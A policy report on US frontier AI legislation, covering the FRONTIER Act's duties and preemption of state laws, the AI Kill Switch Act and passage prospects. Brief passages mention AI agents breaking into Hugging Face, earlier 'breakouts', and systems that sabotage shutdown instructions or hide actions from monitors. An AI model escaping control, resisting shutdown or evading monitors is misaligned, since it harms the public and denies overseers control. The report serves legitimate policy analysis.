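Democrats have more freedom in the states. They gained six governorships, in Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada, Ohio and Texas, and kept all those they were defending, including California, New York, Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania. They also increased the number of state legislative chambers they control from 39 to 51. More states could now pass a frontier AI law without Republican votes. Democratic control doesn't guarantee a strict law, however, since Democratic governors vetoed or weakened earlier AI measures in California, New York and Colorado.

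## The FRONTIER Act and the division of authority

In 2026, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a bargain that the new Democratic Congress will inherit. Developers of frontier models would accept federal safety duties, and in return states would lose much of their power to impose their own. Trahan now wants states to keep much more of that power, and Obernolte has not agreed.

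### The June draft and its freeze

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to write and carry out plans for handling risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents. It would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which writes voluntary guidelines, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

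In exchange, states could not have passed or enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* places this freeze in Section 121 of the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the freeze could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office confirmed this and added to the list a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

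Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

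The 203 state legislators who wrote on June 16 to oppose the freeze doubted that it would stay within its stated limits. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. The draft left states free to regulate what happens once a company deploys a model, but the line between deployment and development is hard to draw. If a state bans chatbots from encouraging suicide, and the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, the company could argue that the state is regulating development.

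The freeze comes from the June draft and is not in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. In late November, however, Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) described it as part of the bill that Obernolte hoped to pass by the end of the year. The Act's own limit on state law covers fewer subjects than the freeze but has no end date, so a state safety law that falls within it would be restricted indefinitely rather than temporarily.

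The confusion is understandable because the sponsors split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has talked about recombining the pieces into one bill, and he could try to restore the freeze then.

### What developers would have to do

The U.S. House bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

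| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, report on risks from internal use, and register with the government |
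| Very large frontier developer | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether their precautions are good enough |

Unlike the state laws, which have $500 million revenue thresholds, the bill would apply its main duties to a laboratory that spends billions on training but still has fairly low sales.

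The framework resembles the one California requires under SB 53, but California lets each company decide how strict its framework is. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements. The annual audit is nearly a copy of the one in Illinois and checks only whether a company followed its own framework.

The assessment for very large developers goes further. Independent verification organizations licensed by the government would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. They would report at least every six months. If they found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

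However, the bill has a strange standard for "adequate" precautions, which are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure major diseases could claim benefits large enough to justify a substantial chance of disaster. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so the result would depend largely on the assessors' choice of method.

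The bill also lets the under secretary raise the 10^26-operation threshold but not lower it. Yet it requires the under secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, which let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. If a model trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 23 at the latest, since its staff connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. The bill's wording might also have covered the earlier breakouts that OpenAI noticed and did not act on. Unlike SB 53, the federal bill counts a loss of control as an incident even if it does no harm.

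The bill's penalties are heavier than California's. Both set a maximum of $1 million per violation, but the federal bill counts each day as a new violation, so a month of noncompliance could cost up to $30 million. States would lose the power to write these rules but gain a part in enforcing them. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and sue under the federal law, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

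The secretary of commerce could order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the bill doesn't require developers to maintain a way of shutting a model down, so a company might be unable to comply with an order.

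### What states would give up

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly cover these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three laws as targets.

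A state could argue that its law isn't "new" because it predates the federal one. The state would probably lose, because the sponsors' summary and the ban on "enforcing" such laws both suggest that older laws are covered too, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by deleting "new."

Section 9(c) then lists what states would keep:

- laws that apply to everyone and do not target AI developers
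- rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as these put no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models
- laws that protect minors from harm by AI
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI

Utah's HB 286 would have lost its public safety plan but probably kept its child protection plan. Under the condition in the second item, a company could again argue that a rule about use is really a rule about how it builds the model, which is what worried the state legislators.

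Some safety measures, such as whistleblower protections, seem to fall outside the ban because they are not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, at least as the bill describes those subjects. The same is true of a kill-switch requirement, so California could perhaps still enact one. But the bill covers outside assessments of how a company manages catastrophic risk, so California probably could not require independent tests of whether the switch works, which Newsom wanted. A developer could also argue that a state shutdown order obstructs the federal system of emergency orders.

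The ban on incident reporting rules is broader than the other two. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model, which limits most of the disclosure and audit bans to such models. The incident reporting ban covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. A state could not require the developer of a small biology model to report its theft, and the bill would not require a report either.

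Section 9 also has no start date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later, and the government would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports. California would have to stop enforcing its framework rules up to a year before the federal ones replaced them. Delaying Section 9 until the federal duties were in force would fix this without changing the rest of the bargain.

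### Trahan's floor

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published a new summary of the bill on November 19 that replaces this ban with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build its successors. Her version addresses loss of control more directly than the July bill, but she had not released its full text by late November.

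The elections probably made this change possible. In July, Trahan needed Republican support to pass anything, and she had to accept preemption to get it. With Democrats about to control both chambers, she can ask for more, and Politico reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

A federal floor removes much of what companies stood to gain. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road", but under a floor they would still have to check whether any state had gone beyond the federal rule. Their best argument against a floor is that if three states each required a different kind of auditor, a developer would have to give three outside groups access to its most sensitive files, which would raise the risk of a leak without necessarily making the model safer. This also supports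 having one good audit that every state accepts, which Congress could provide for without banning stricter state rules on other subjects.

Safety and consumer groups object to a federal ceiling because it would fix the rules at whatever Congress could agree on in one year. The technology is changing quickly, and Congress rarely revisits a law soon after passing it. SB 53 supports the objection, since California's governor wanted to widen the law's definition of an incident within a year of signing it. Public Citizen asked for a federal "regulatory floor" in November 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

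Under a federal floor, someone still has to decide which state laws are more protective. New York's final law has the same 72-hour deadline as the FRONTIER Act but counts fewer events as incidents, so its reporting rule would probably be preempted. The decision is harder when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. A judge could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and the method would affect how many state duties remain in force. If Congress left the decision to the Commerce Department, an administration hostile to state laws could declare most of them less protective.

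### The Illinois audit under three sets of rules

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The future of that requirement depends on what Congress does.

If Congress passed the July bill, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement. Audits are one of the three banned subjects, and the sponsors named the Illinois act as a target. A federal audit requirement would take effect a year after the bill became law. If the president signed the bill in June 2027, for example, the federal requirement would begin in June 2028, five months after the Illinois one would have. The public would lose little in this case, because the federal audit is nearly identical and the largest developers would also be assessed on whether their precautions were adequate.

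The outcome under Trahan's floor is unclear because each audit is stricter in some ways. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act's rules on both frameworks and disclosures, while the July bill's auditor checks only the framework. But the federal penalties grow every day, whereas Illinois caps penalties at $3 million per violation. Illinois already lets developers satisfy its act by following a federal law with comparable audits, so one audit could meet both laws and the practical effect might be small.

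With no federal law, the Illinois duty would simply begin on schedule, and customers in other states would benefit from the same audits.

The July bill and the floor would differ most later, when a state wanted to strengthen its rules. If the first Illinois audits turned out to be superficial, for example, the state might want auditors to test models directly, as the Massachusetts Senate has proposed. Illinois could require this under a floor, but Section 9(b) of the July bill would prevent it, and the state would have to persuade Congress instead.

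### What the governors asked for

The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced principles on November 22 for the "incoming Congress" to use. A bipartisan group of governors, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, wrote them under Wes Moore of Maryland, Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah. The council's name sounds much closer to the White House's language than to Moore's criticism of the White House in October.

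Moore said the governors agree that "humans must stay in control". According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, their principles call for the federal government to oversee national and international risks and for states to govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee, such as consumer protection, work and child safety. A social media post that Townhall reproduced adds that the council wants independent evaluations or audits of frontier models, as well as reports of serious safety incidents.

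Loss of control is mostly a risk of development, so it would fall to Washington under the governors' division. The July bill is similar. The federal government would take over regulating the main duties of developers, and the states would regulate use. The governors' division fits less well with what California, New York and Illinois are doing, since all three regulate development. Newsom was also asking lawmakers for new rules on development in the same month.

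The governors also want Congress to respect state protections, and said they would judge any attempt at preemption by their association's existing principles on federalism. In the House, Obernolte can therefore cite governors of both parties as wanting Washington to handle the national risks, while Trahan can cite their opposition to broad preemption of state laws. The principles don't settle whether California may keep a law on catastrophic risk once Congress has passed a weaker one. Governors from both parties may have found it easier to agree on the general division of authority than on that question.

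### Rival bills on loss of control

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would require developers to maintain the technical means to limit or shut down a model. They would have to be able to block users, cut a model's computing power or turn off particular capabilities, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary of homeland security could order a response proportionate to the danger if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior.

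The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill most directly about loss of control. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* lists Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, two groups that campaign for AI safety rules, among the bill's supporters. As Anadolu Agency describes the bill, it covers a company only if the company offers its AI system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. This leaves a serious gap, because an unreleased model meets neither condition, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

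Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety", as Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes him. His first point is fair, since officials could not have stopped a July attack that OpenAI itself had not noticed. But the company also needs a working switch, and it can act faster than the government. His second point would apply to any safety standard, and it is a better argument for raising the minimum than for having none.

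*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Two House bills give the power to different departments. The Kill Switch Act gives it to Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act gives it to Commerce and bars any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, a developer could challenge an emergency order from Homeland Security in court.

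Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced models for dangers including loss of control, and developers could not release a model without taking part. This is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which does not require government tests before release. Bernie Sanders's proposed pause would go further than either bill.

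Two other Republican senators have also proposed less regulation. Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI developers apply to have rules that impede their work waived or modified. Marsha Blackburn, whose opposition helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a draft in March 2026 that would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). Her positions are consistent if she mainly wants states to keep their laws on children and artists, but they show that a senator who opposed the moratorium won't necessarily support state laws on loss of control.

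### The chances of passage

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill still had not had a hearing in September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on the whole package in December. On November 22 he said that Congress "could get this done this year".

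The package is very unlikely to pass before the old Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when all unpassed bills expire. Both chambers would need to pass it within a few weeks, while its two main authors disagree about its most important clause. Leaders could attach it to the annual defense bill, but the AI provisions lawmakers were pushing for there concerned chip exports. Democrats also have little reason to accept a ceiling in December when they will control both chambers in January.

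A floor version has a good chance of passing the new House. Democrats will have a large majority, and Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that outside audits and disclosure already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Moran also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, and more than two dozen House members have joined it. The main threat to the bill in the House may be a dispute over which committee writes it. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

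In the Senate, 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. In March, the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) called preemption a "heavy lift" because Republicans needed Democratic votes for it. The same 60-vote threshold now lets Republicans block a bill without preemption. Hawley is a plausible supporter, and John Kennedy and Kevin Cramer rejected the president's dismissal of the danger. But a senator who believes in the danger could still think one national standard is the right response.

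President Trump is the bigger obstacle. In November 2025 he told Republicans to stop state regulation through the defense bill or "pass a separate Bill". The White House's March framework opposed any state regulation of AI development, which Trahan's floor would allow. If Trump vetoed a bill containing that floor, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. If every Democrat voted to override, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

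He might sign something closer to the July bill. It would give him the preemption he has wanted since 2025, and the accord he signed in September says it may make sense to write outside audits into law. But it would also create a new federal regulator, which his March framework advised against. A compromise might allow only a federal system for incident reports, where separate state forms add little, and let states go further on audits and evaluations.

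Democrats can wait for a better offer, because without a federal law the state laws stay in force and more states can add their own. Developers and the White House lose more from delay, which may eventually make them accept a federal minimum that states can exceed. But waiting would leave the federal government without a general right to learn about a loss of control or a power designed to stop one.
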